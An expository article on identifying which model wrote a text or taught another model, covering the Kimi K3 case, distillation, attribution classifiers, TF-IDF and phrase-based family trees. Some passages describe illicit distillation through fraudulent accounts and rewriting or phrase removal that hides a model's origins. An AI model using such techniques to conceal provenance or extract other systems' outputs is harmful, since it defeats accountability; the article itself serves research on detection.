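# Tracing model lineage through stylistic fingerprints and idiosyncrasies

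## What is being traced, and from what evidence

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek differ measurably in their wording, their formatting and the answers they tend to give when a question leaves room for choice. A *fingerprint* is any pattern, intended or not, that helps to tell one model's output from another's. Companies often train new models on text generated by older ones, which passes on some of these patterns. Researchers have therefore begun to treat fingerprints as evidence of *lineage*, meaning the models, checkpoints (saved states of a model in development) and model-generated data used to make a model.

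Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a screenshot soon spread on social media in which the model introduced itself as Claude, the assistant made by the American company Anthropic. Suspicion followed almost at once, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. On 17 July, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, asked K3 who it was ten times, without giving it any other instructions. It answered "Kimi" six times and "Claude" four times. When they sampled the same service again on 20 July, K3 did not claim to be Claude in any of forty runs. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, their write-up, suggests that Moonshot had changed something on its servers. Two days later, a White House official accused Moonshot of having used an Anthropic model to develop K3,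 according to Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*. Other researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*.

Four answers out of ten are a real observation, but they have more than one possible explanation. Moonshot may have trained K3 on Claude's outputs, or K3 may have picked up the name from the web, where text by and about Claude is now common. The MATS researchers say that the answers are not proof. Models that are not under suspicion also misidentify themselves. *Some models don't identify with their official name* documents that Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, has given its name as ChatGPT and its maker as DeepSeek. Better evidence has to come from something other than a model's claims about its identity, and what could count as better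 depends on how a model produces text and how training changes the model.

### How models acquire habits and pass them on

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software picks one token, usually at random, weighted by those probabilities, then adds it to the text, and the process repeats. After "The film was", one model might give "great" a probability of 0.30 and "excellent" 0.10, while another might reverse those probabilities. A single choice reveals very little about which model made it, but a long answer contains hundreds of such choices.

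The probability of a whole reply y, made of n tokens and following a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Such products become tiny very quickly, so researchers usually work with the *loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability per token:

ℓ(x, y) = −(1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

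A model that gave every token of a text a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 on that text (using natural logarithms). If each probability were one tenth, the loss would be about 2.30. Lower loss means the text is more probable under the model. Anyone who can read the probabilities can compute the loss even for text the model did not write, and several detection methods depend on this.

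Developers shape the probabilities in two stages. In *pretraining* they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant, typically by fine-tuning it on example dialogues and then rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks prefer. Base models from different companies can be told apart even though they are trained on much the same sources, including Wikipedia and the Common Crawl archive of web pages. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier distinguished four model families with 87.3% accuracy for the base models and 96.3% for the post-trained versions. The gap suggests that post-training adds habits of its own, but the base models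 continued passages of web text while the post-trained ones answered chat prompts, which could also explain part of the gap.

*Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. The outputs are usually plain text. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer collects prompts x₁ to x_N, sends each to the teacher, records the reply yᵢ, and fine-tunes the student on the resulting pairs, which lowers the student's loss on the teacher's replies. The developer needs only an ordinary account, not access to the teacher's weights. The training reinforces the teacher's incidental habits along with the abilities the developer wanted, because it raises the probability of the teacher's usual opening word in the same way as it raises the probability of a correct step in a proof.

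In the other form the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. At each position the training compares the two models' distributions over the whole vocabulary and minimises

−Σᵥ p_teacher(v) × log p_student(v)

where v runs over all possible tokens. A sampled reply about the film contains only the one word "great". The teacher's probabilities also carry the information that "excellent" was a third as likely, so the student learns more from each position. But this requires probabilities for the full vocabulary, which a company's own engineers have and outside customers generally do not. Accusations that one company has distilled another's model are for this reason mostly about text.

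Distillation is legitimate in itself. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) traces the idea to work by Rich Caruana and his team in 2006, and the terms "teacher" and "student" to Geoffrey Hinton and others in 2015. It adds that in October 2024 OpenAI was still encouraging developers to distil its leading models through its own service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of illicitly distilling Claude, but also acknowledges that the method is legitimate and that leading companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

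Because of this borrowing, a model may have no single teacher. Rawat and colleagues mention X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B, a coding model whose developers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on prompts from OpenAI's o3-mini and solutions to them from several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. The public dispute also tends to leave out American companies' borrowing from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, among others to generate early training data for its model Inkling. If K2.5 had learned from Claude, Inkling could carry traces of Claude without Thinking Machines ever having queried it.

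### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether K3 "is really Claude" may be asking any of three questions. The first is which model wrote a given text (*source attribution*). The second is which model's outputs a given student model was trained on (*teacher attribution*). The third is whether the student picked up the teacher's values and behaviour as well as its phrases (*inheritance*).

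Identifying the source of a text does not establish what the supposed author model was trained on, if only because a service may use a different model from the one it names. In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' prompts to Claude and presented the replies as their own (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, 2026; dpa-AFX, *KI-Firma Anthropic wirft chinesischen Rivalen Schummelei vor*, 2026). The claim comes from a competitor, but if it is true, a classifier that attributed a reply from Moonshot's Kimi service to Claude could be correct. The finding would then be evidence about forwarding and would have no bearing on what Moonshot had trained its own model on.

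The second reason, which holds even when the service is honest, is that a student's text need not look much like its teacher's. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) distilled the small model GPT-2 from five teachers and measured how closely each student's outputs resembled those of each candidate. Overall similarity was almost useless for identifying the true teacher. Subtler features worked better, but researchers had to look for them specifically.

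Identifying the teacher also doesn't establish what the student inherited. Wadhwa and colleagues imagine a start-up that distils one narrow skill, such as summarisation, from a large proprietary model. The resulting student would not necessarily refuse the requests that its teacher refuses. Anthropic's case against its rivals relies on this difference, arguing that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The survey of misnamed models instead suggests that values may transfer as an unnoticed side effect. Neither Anthropic nor the survey provides measurements to support its view.

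Good behaviour is no safer a basis for inferring lineage. In the MATS experiments, K3 almost never took a deceptive option when a scenario promised a reward for lying (1% of 120 trials). This matches both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which come from rival companies, so the result cannot identify either model as K3's teacher.

### What an investigator can get hold of

How well these questions can be answered depends on the investigator's access to the model. Text requires the least access, since anyone with an account can collect it. Text alone is enough to train a classifier to recognise which model wrote a passage, and Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 texts from each model to do this. It also allows some teacher attribution, though the results are weaker.

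Investigators reach the model through a service, which can interfere with the evidence. The survey of misnamed models had to drop 25 models because every available host inserted hidden instructions ahead of the user's question. When the MATS researchers put politically sensitive questions to K3, Moonshot's filter rejected 40 of 48 requests before they reached the model. K3's claims to be Claude also disappeared within three days, so anyone who first looked on 20 July could not have reproduced them.

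Token probabilities allow a different kind of test. With text alone an investigator must wait for the suspect to produce something characteristic. With probabilities the investigator can take replies from each candidate teacher and compute the suspect's loss on them. The candidates may be closed models, because the scoring requires only their text; the pool that Rawat and colleagues used included Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o1. The raw loss turned out to be a poor guide, since some text is easy for any model to predict, and their method instead compares the suspect with a *reference model*, an earlier or related checkpoint. (One of the six authors works at OpenAI, which has an interest in such detection.)

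An investigator who has the weights gets all of this without an intermediary, and can run the same file years later without filters or silent updates. The investigator can also check whether one model began as a copy of another by comparing their weights directly. Distillation is a separate matter, because training on a teacher's text copies none of its weights, and the two models may not even have the same architecture. When Moonshot promised K3's full weights for 27 July, The Insider remarked that they might clarify the model's origin. They could do so by letting outsiders measure K3's loss on Claude's text, but outsiders could not compare them directly with Claude's weights, which Anthropic does not publish.

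The provider's usage logs are a different kind of evidence because they cover the teacher's side of the exchange. Anthropic says that three companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, figures that could not be obtained by analysing a student's style. But logs only record that replies were sent. The provider has to infer what the recipient did with them and which company was behind a fraudulent account. Outsiders cannot check either inference while the provider keeps the logs private, and the provider is usually a party to the dispute. Logs can also miss distillation altogether. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

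A teacher model's owner can also put a *planted mark* into its outputs in advance, a statistical signal that a model later trained on those outputs should pick up. Rawat and colleagues cite work in which further training weakened or removed such marks.

### Candidate pools and chance

Attribution by style is much older than language models. In the early 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted common words such as "upon" in the *Federalist Papers* and concluded that James Madison, rather than Alexander Hamilton, had written the twelve disputed essays. They could do this because historians had already narrowed the candidates to those two men.

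A method's *candidate pool* is the list of models it can choose from, and a *closed-set* method assumes that the true source is on that list. Sun and colleagues' best-known result uses a closed-set method with a pool of five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). They used the same number of texts from each model, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time, which is the *chance level*. Their classifier was right 97.1% of the time.

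Accuracy is hard to interpret without the chance level. The same researchers report 59.8% accuracy for telling apart four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, where chance is 25%. They report 59.6% for telling whether a single model had picked its tokens by random draw or by always taking the most probable one, where chance is 50%. The sizes are therefore moderately distinguishable, but the sampling methods are barely so.

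The closed-set assumption matters even more outside the laboratory. If the five-model classifier is given a text by Llama, it will still name one of its five candidates, because it can give no other answer. Suppose an investigator gives it 1,000 texts, half from the five models and half from others. Even if it keeps its 97.1% accuracy on the first half, it will get about 486 of those texts right and all 500 of the others wrong, for an overall accuracy just under 49%. Wadhwa and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations of their work on teachers.

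*Open-set* methods can answer "none of these". Rawat and colleagues name a teacher only when the margin between the two highest-scoring candidates exceeds a threshold. If the true teacher is in the pool, it should score well above the runner-up, and if it is absent, the top scores should be close together. The threshold has to be chosen using models whose teachers are already known. Lowering it catches more real distillation but also leads to more accusations against models that taught the student nothing.

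## Classifying which model wrote a text

Sun and colleagues reached 97.1% on five chat models with an ordinary text classifier whose design has nothing specific to language models. The result is informative because of how they built the data.

Sun and colleagues sent every model the same prompts from UltraChat, a public collection of dialogues. If one model had received mostly cookery questions, a classifier could have identified it by topic. Because the prompts were identical, any accuracy above chance has to come from differences in how the models answered. They trained the classifier on 10,000 of each model's 11,000 answers and tested it on the other 1,000.

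The classifier has two parts. An *embedding model*, here one called LLM2vec, converts a text into a vector h, a long list of numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. A *classification head* multiplies the vector by a table of weights W and adds a constant b for each candidate, which gives one score per candidate, s = Wh + b. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(model k | text) = exp(s_k) / Σⱼ exp(s_j)

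Training adjusts both parts so that the true source of each training answer receives a higher probability. The classifier then attributes a new text to the candidate with the highest probability. Even with BERT, an embedding model from 2018, accuracy on the same five candidates was still 91.1%.

The classifier easily separated any two of the chat models, with accuracies from 97.2% (ChatGPT against DeepSeek) to 99.9% (Gemini against DeepSeek). Models from one family are harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 59.8% across four sizes of Qwen2.5, but it varied widely between pairs of sizes. The classifier could barely distinguish the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters (63.1%, where chance is 50%), but it reached 85.5% for 14 against 72 billion.

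To check whether a classifier had learned something peculiar to UltraChat, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on answers to one set of prompts and tested them on answers to another. The answers came from four smaller open models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral). The classifier trained on UltraChat scored 96.3% on UltraChat itself. On two collections of real users' conversations, it scored 92.4% (WildChat) and 89.9% (LMSYS-Chat). Across all combinations of four prompt sets, the lowest score was 88.3%.

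The classifier's 59.6% accuracy at telling two sampling methods apart was its best result for any pair, and for one pair it did no better than guessing. With five settings of the *temperature*, which controls how strongly the random draw favours probable tokens, its accuracy was 37.9%, where chance is 20%. Investigators usually cannot see a service's settings, but if answers sampled in different ways are this hard to tell apart, an unknown temperature should make the model only slightly harder to identify. Sun and colleagues tested this on only one model.

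### Where the signal lies

To find which features of the answers identify the model that wrote them, Sun and colleagues altered all the answers in one way, trained a new classifier on the altered answers, and measured how much accuracy remained.

| Version of the answers | What is missing from it | Accuracy (chance 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | 97.1% |
| Special characters deleted | punctuation and layout | 95.1% |
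| Words shuffled | punctuation, layout and word order | 88.9% |
| Letters shuffled | the words themselves | 39.1% |
| Formatting marks only | all wording | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased | much of the exact wording | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | the English wording | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | layout, length and most detail | 58.1% |

Shuffling the words leaves only which words occurred and how often, and that was enough to identify the source of almost nine answers in ten. Accuracy was about six points lower than with unshuffled words, and even this gap may overstate the importance of word order, because the embedding model had learned from normal sentences. Shuffling the letters destroys the words too, and most of the accuracy is lost. The five models use letters in almost the same proportions, so the fingerprint must lie mainly in the choice of words.

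Formatting also provides evidence of which model wrote a text. Sun and colleagues replaced all the text with "xxx", keeping only bold, italics, headers, lists and code blocks, and the classifier was still right 73.1% of the time. Deleting punctuation and layout instead lowered accuracy by only two points, so most of the original accuracy does not depend on formatting. A classifier that can recognise an answer by its layout can usually recognise it by its words too, so stripping out the bullet points does little to hide a text's source.

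Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the answers and translate them into Chinese. Because classification scores stayed high, they conclude that meaning plays a larger part than exact wording. The experiment does not establish this, since the rewritten answers may have kept much of their original form. A request to paraphrase does not ask for a different length, order of points or set of headings, and a Chinese translation can keep all three.

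*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) compared one model from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, so chance was 12.5%. A classifier combining several kinds of feature identified the source of 81.4% of the original answers, and of 71.9% after another model had fully paraphrased them. Also cropping the beginnings and endings and removing layout, capitals and punctuation lowered accuracy to 55.9%. Much of what survives a paraphrase is therefore form, but not all of it, since 55.9% is still more than four times chance.

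Summaries come closer to isolating content, because a single paragraph can't keep the original layout or most of the original sentences. Sun and colleagues report 58.1% accuracy on summaries, nearly three times chance. Some characteristic words may have remained in the summaries, but more likely the models also differ in which points they include when they answer the same question.

### Counting words and phrases

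Since word counts carry so much of the signal, a much simpler classifier comes fairly close to the neural one. Sun and colleagues listed every word and every pair of adjacent words in the answers and gave each a *TF-IDF* value (term frequency–inverse document frequency). For a phrase t in a text d,

tf-idf(t, d) = (number of times t occurs in d) × log(N / n_t)

where N is the number of texts in the collection and n_t is the number of texts that contain t. The value is high when a phrase is frequent in this text and rare in the others.

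Suppose there are two models, A and B, with two texts from each, and that we track three phrases. The counts are invented.

| | "certainly" | "according to" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 (model A) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Text 2 (model A) | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Text 3 (model B) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Text 4 (model B) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| log(N / n_t) | log(4/2) = 0.69 | log(4/1) = 1.39 | log(4/4) = 0 |

*Logistic regression* then learns a weight for each phrase, multiplies each TF-IDF value by its weight and adds up the results. It converts the total z into a probability that model A wrote the text, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose training produces a weight of +3 for "certainly" and −2 for "according to". A new text contains "certainly" once and "the" five times. Its total is 3 × 0.69, or about 2.1, which gives model A a probability of 89%. If the same text also contains "according to" once, the total drops by 2 × 1.39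 to about −0.7. The probability for model A falls to 33%, so the classifier attributes the text to model B.

The word "the" has no effect in this example because it occurs in every text, so its logarithm is zero. Ignoring such words can discard evidence. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four chat models. Common software for computing TF-IDF adds a constant to the logarithm so these words keep some weight.

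With five candidate models, each phrase has a separate weight for each model. Sun and colleagues' version was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the fine-tuned embedding model on text without special characters. But anyone can read the weights and see which phrases decided the result. The phrases that pointed most strongly to GPT-4o included "such as", "certainly" and "overall", and those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet included "here", "according to" and "based on". Several of these are ways of opening an answer. GPT-4o often started with "certainly" or "below is", while Claude tended to refer back to the prompt. This helps explain why the neural classifier was right about half the time when it could read only the first token.

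Layout differed just as visibly. GPT-4o tended to use headers and bolded the key point of each list item, whereas many of Claude's answers used plain lists with no bold text or headers.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Sun and colleagues' method remains accurate on the successors to GPT-4o and its 2024 contemporaries when the classifier is retrained. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied it to five model families, represented by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small and the older Llama 3 70B. They trained on about 30,000 texts from each and got 99.6% accuracy on new texts of the same kinds, where chance was 20%.

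Counting methods do well on newer systems too. In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, Żatuchin (2026), who is affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI, analysed 5,028 answers to questions about gifts, brands and companies from GPT-5.2, Grok, Perplexity's sonar-pro and Gemini 3 Flash with and without web search. A length limit had cut off many of the Gemini answers in mid-sentence, which would have made them easy to identify, so he kept only the first 800 characters of every answer. A TF-IDF classifier that used short runs of characters instead of words was right 97.8% of the time, compared with 31.5% for always naming the most common system. Using only 24 statistics about formatting gave 95.8%. This is far above the 73.1% that Sun and colleagues found for formatting marks, perhaps because Żatuchin's questions were all similar and each system had a fixed way of laying out its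 recommendations.

Modarres and colleagues report a lower accuracy, 81.4%, but their task was harder. They had eight candidate models instead of five, with only about 800 answers from each, and they used logistic regression instead of a fine-tuned neural network. They also confirm that models from the same family are difficult to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, the combined classifier was right between 61% and 72% of the time (chance is 50%). *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a test with almost unconstrained prompts, in which a classifier identified the right family for 80.4% of the texts and the right individual model for 49.6%.

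Researchers trained and tested all of these classifiers on the same models. But companies now release new versions every few months, so Ko and colleagues measured how well classifiers identify versions newer than those they were trained on. They trained on GPT-5 and tested on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and a version of GPT-5.6, trained on Opus 4.6 and tested on Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and did the same for the other three families. The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method fell from 99.6% to 72.0%. It was 65.3% when the texts also came from unfamiliar fields (patents and questions from the Stack Exchange websites) and the models were instructed to adopt a persona.

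Ko and colleagues propose a method, ATLAS, that loses less accuracy. They argue that a classifier trained to separate families relies on any feature that distinguishes the training texts, including details that the next version no longer shares. ATLAS instead adapts one open model, Qwen2.5-7B, separately to each family, training it to predict that family's texts. To classify a new text, it calculates how probable each token is under each adapted version, limits the influence of any one token, and picks the family with the best average. ATLAS was right 84.3% of the time on later versions, and 74.3% when the field and persona changed as well. These are the developers' own tests, but the ordering of the methods seems plausible. Most of the problem remains, since ATLAS still assigned about one in six texts from later versions to the wrong family.

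A classifier that has seen only one version of each model family may mistake that version's habits for the company's. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) trained no classifier. They showed large commercial models one text at a time and asked which developer and model had produced it, without giving a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Opus 5.5 did so even for two models released after it. These results suggest that some habits last from one version to the next within a company, and that a model that has read a great deal of text by earlier versions can recognise them.

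The 98% needs some care, however. It is the share of texts by these three companies that the detectors recognised, and it is not the chance that a verdict of "Anthropic" is correct. For texts by the other eight companies, Fable 5.2 named the right one only 35% of the time and the other detectors did worse, often answering Anthropic or OpenAI instead. A verdict in favour of a famous company is therefore less reliable than the headline figure suggests. The detectors were also poor at naming the exact model. Fable 5.2 did so for 64% of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. (One of the study's authors works at Google DeepMind and another at Pangram Labs, which sells a detector of AI-written text.)

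Desai and colleagues also asked the detectors for their reasons and pooled the answers into a profile of each company's style. In these profiles, GPT models hedge their claims, point out gaps in the evidence, like aphorisms and, in news articles, leave out the comma before "and" in a list. Claude models treat opposing views charitably, use dry wit, end quietly and put spaces around dashes. Gemini models pile up adjectives and clichés, mix curly with straight quotation marks and invent named sources for news stories. The profiles are based on stated reasons rather than measurements, so they could reflect a stereotype the detectors share, though some features, like quotation marks, are easy to check by counting. The profiles have little in common with the phrases of 2024, partly no doubt because a model writing a short story has no reason to begin with "certainly". Lists of telltale phrases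 go out of date quickly and do not carry over from one kind of writing to another.

### Short texts and style instructions

In real cases the text may be short, or the user may have told the model how to write. Short length is a modest problem as long as nobody has altered the text. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose with the amount of text but began to level off at about 256 tokens. Ko and colleagues reached 99.6% accuracy on texts of only 90 to 220 words.

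Classifiers are less accurate when a text is both short and rewritten. Modarres and colleagues took answers that a model had fully paraphrased, removed their layout and punctuation, and gave the classifier only 50 words from each. It was right about 22% of the time with words from the beginning or the middle and 27% with words from the end, compared with about 50% with the whole answer. Chance was 12.5%.

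Telling models to write in a fixed style lowers classification accuracy only a little. For the four small open models tested by Sun and colleagues, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models were asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they were asked for plain text without formatting. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, imposed a much tighter constraint by giving all models the same instructions for analysing political statements. A small fine-tuned classifier had to attribute each analysis to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large or a fifth class for other models. On 24 statements absent from its training data, it had an F1 score of 0.978. (F1 combines how many of a model's texts the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model; 1 is perfect.) With so few statements, the exact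 figure is unreliable. GPT-5.2 repeatedly used the phrase "not verifiable as stated", which illustrates how a fingerprint can survive in a prescribed role.

In these experiments, the classifier had trained on answers written under the same instruction as the test answers. Ko and colleagues tested it under a new instruction by training on answers without a persona and testing on answers with one, in the two unfamiliar fields. Sun and colleagues' method still reached 95.0%. So the classifier worked well when both the topic and the manner were new, for the models it was trained on.

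But a change of conditions can also make a classifier fail completely for one model. Żatuchin tested his classifier on a held-out set of answers for which all the systems had web access and some prompts asked for sources. It attributed none of the 120 Grok answers to Grok. The different prompts and the web search may have changed the layout of the answers, but it is also unknown whether the held-out answers came from the same version of Grok as the training answers. The classifier still recognised other systems, so an average across systems would have hidden this failure.

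The task affects accuracy more than the style instruction does. When Modarres and colleagues tested their classifier on a new set of prompts, it identified the model behind 95.3% of the answers that gave arguments or advice and 84.7% of the explanations, but only 35.9% of the rewrites of a given text and 39.4% of the answers that combined given sources. Sticking closely to someone else's material leaves less room for a model's own habits of wording and content, which make up its fingerprint. An investigator would thus have much more success with an opinion piece than with a lightly reworded press release. Accuracy is also low when the classifier is applied to a language it wasn't trained on. A classifier trained on English answers was right 39.0% of the time on Chinese answers and 34.8% on Persian ones, where chance was again 12.5%.

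### Rewritten and edited texts

Sun and colleagues' classifier reached 91.4% accuracy on paraphrased answers after training on 10,000 paraphrased answers per model, all rewritten by GPT-4o mini using the same prompt. This shows that information about the source remained in the text, but not that a classifier trained only on original answers would find it, so paraphrasing may still hide the source from such a classifier.

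In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) collected texts about financial risk from seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. He trained a TF-IDF classifier on only these original texts to identify which model wrote each one. Random guessing would be correct about 14% of the time. He then had other models rewrite the texts.

| Text given to a classifier trained on originals | Accuracy |
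|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrased by a model from another family | 53.1% |
| Rewritten to make the source harder to detect | 46.9% |
| Rewritten in the style of a company's annual report | 29.0% |

Translating the texts to another language and back barely reduced accuracy, presumably because so many of the original words returned. Asking for an imitation of the risk section of an American company's annual report reduced accuracy more than asking for a rewrite that would evade detection. Like the classifier based on word counts, a neural classifier failed on these imitations, and its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 9.4%. That is below chance, so the rewritten texts must have resembled the writing of other candidate models more than that of their actual source.

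Armstrong then added rewritten texts to the training data, this time using a classifier based on runs of characters. Accuracy on the kinds of rewriting it had seen rose to between 99.3% and 99.8%. When he left one kind out of training and tested on it, accuracy averaged 95.7%, with a low of 83.4% for the imitated annual reports. This resolves the apparent conflict with Sun and colleagues. Rewriting preserves much of the evidence, but in features that a classifier trained on originals has not learned to use. Someone who knows roughly how a text was altered can train a classifier for it, but otherwise the classifier can give a wrong answer without any warning. Armstrong also allowed a classifier to abstain when it was unsure. It settled on a single wrong model for only 0.3% of paraphrased texts, but for 41% of the imitated annual reports.

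In all these experiments a model did the rewriting. Much text that people publish under their own names has instead been edited by humans, and there is little evidence about the effects of that editing. Modarres and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations cannot represent the full range of what human editors do. The closest test is *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), in which people revised model-written drafts to match their own style. Software then measured how much the results resembled the participants' unaided writing and other model-written text. In one published example, the edits brought the draft closer to the participant's own writing and further from that of models, but in another they brought it no closer to the participant's style.

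Neither measurement shows whether a classifier could still have identified the model that wrote the draft. Identifying the model is arguably easier after human editing than after a full paraphrase, because many people change only a few sentences. When Modarres and colleagues had a model paraphrase about a third of the sentences in each answer, accuracy fell only from 81.4% to 77.9%. But a person who rewrites heavily introduces their own habits, and an investigator will rarely have thousands of samples of that person's editing to train a classifier on.

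## Comparing models by their phrases and answer distributions

A classifier labels one text at a time, while other methods pool many outputs from each model into a profile and measure the distances between profiles. Researchers can draw these distances as a map or a family tree. Commentators have used such trees to argue about which model learned from which, but the distances only measure how alike the models are.

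### Phrase profiles and family trees

"Slop" is slang for the words and phrases that language models overuse. Sam Paech, an independent developer who maintains EQ-Bench, a site with a test of models' creative writing, built a toolkit called "slop forensics" that compares models by their slop. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, describe how to profile a model. They collected 2,000 outputs from each model in response to creative-writing prompts from Reddit. They then counted single words, pairs of words and runs of three, leaving very common words out of the phrases. For each pattern p they divided its frequency in the model's writing by its frequency in human writing:

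ρ(p) = f_model(p) / f_human(p)

The human word frequencies came from a general word list, and the phrase frequencies came from Reddit fiction and Project Gutenberg books. The patterns with the highest ratios make up the model's profile.

For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the ratio was 85,513 for the name "Elara" and 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs", which is a phrase like "her heart hammered against her ribs" with the common words removed. Ratios this large partly reflect how rare a pattern is in the human texts, where a few more or fewer occurrences of a rare name can greatly change its ratio. Even so, Paech and colleagues found that the profiles cluster within model families and differ between them.

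To build a tree from the profiles, the toolkit merges them into a common list of overused terms, according to SourcePulse's *slop-forensics by sam-paech*. It then treats each model as a species and its use of each term as a genetic trait, and passes the data to PHYLIP, a free package for inferring evolutionary trees. Of the several methods listed in PHYLIP's documentation, from the University of Washington, slop forensics uses *parsimony*, which looks for the tree that needs the fewest changes. Teaching material from the Eaton Lab describes this as proposing a tree, counting the changes it requires, then trying other trees and keeping the best.

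Suppose there are four models. A and B both overuse "Elara" and "shimmered", while B and C both overuse "unsettlingly". A tree that pairs A with B and C with D needs one change each for "Elara" and "shimmered", on the branch between the two pairs. It needs two for "unsettlingly", which must have arisen separately in B and C, for a total of four. Pairing B with C and A with D would take five changes, and pairing A with C and B with D would take six, so the program returns the first tree. If PHYLIP is not available, the toolkit uses hierarchical clustering instead, which groups models by overall similarity.

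Slop forensics became known when DeepSeek updated its reasoning model R1 in late May 2025. Within days, *Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry* (Breunig, 2025) reported Paech's finding that the new R1's phrases had become less like those of OpenAI's models and more like those of Google's Gemini models. Breunig wrote that DeepSeek had "likely" switched from OpenAI to Gemini as its source of synthetic data.

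The shift is better evidence than a single snapshot of R1. *DeepSeek R1's update leads all open models* reports that the original R1 and the update are both fine-tuned versions of the same model, DeepSeek-V3 from late 2024. The shift must therefore have come from later training, not from a new base model. But DeepSeek disclosed neither the data nor the methods of that training, so outsiders cannot check what caused the shift. DeepSeek may have collected Gemini's outputs itself or used datasets that other people had generated with Gemini. It may also have begun to reward a style of writing that happens to resemble Gemini's.

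Breunig also notes that models are converging. "Elara" was once distinctive, but several companies' models now use it in fantasy stories, which he attributes to shared datasets and to developers generating data with the same models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) notes more generally that language models often struggle to produce varied creative writing. As more models use the same few names and phrases, each name or phrase becomes weaker evidence of where a model got it.

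Developers can also remove these phrases, and *Antislop*, by Paech and colleagues, is mainly about how to do so. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to avoid lists of 2,000 to 8,000 patterns, which cut the patterns' frequency by 83% to 92% and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. They did not test the effect on family trees, but a tree built on overused phrases would presumably place the altered model elsewhere. A company could easily try to hide a model's origins this way.

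### Comparing the frequencies of short answers

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) compares models using a measure from population genetics, and needs no list of phrases or sample of human writing. A model corresponds to a population, a prompt to a gene, and the possible continuations to the variants of that gene. The prompts are lines of mathematics or code, cut off after 20 to 100 characters. Each model continues each line 32 times. With 128 lines, that makes 4,096 short queries per model.

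The prompts must leave some choice, but not too much. Nearly every model continues "May the force be with" with "you", so that prompt cannot separate them. A prompt that no two models ever continue the same way is just as useless. When models divide text into tokens differently, Yax and colleagues compare only the first four characters of each continuation. Otherwise, a model that produces "Biden" as one token would seem to differ from a model that produces "Bi" and then "den".

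Let P₁(a|g) be the share of model 1's replies to prompt g that consist of answer a. The similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √[Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²]

where each sum runs over all prompts and answers. S is 1 when the models give the same answers equally often and 0 when they have no answer in common. The distance is D = −log S.

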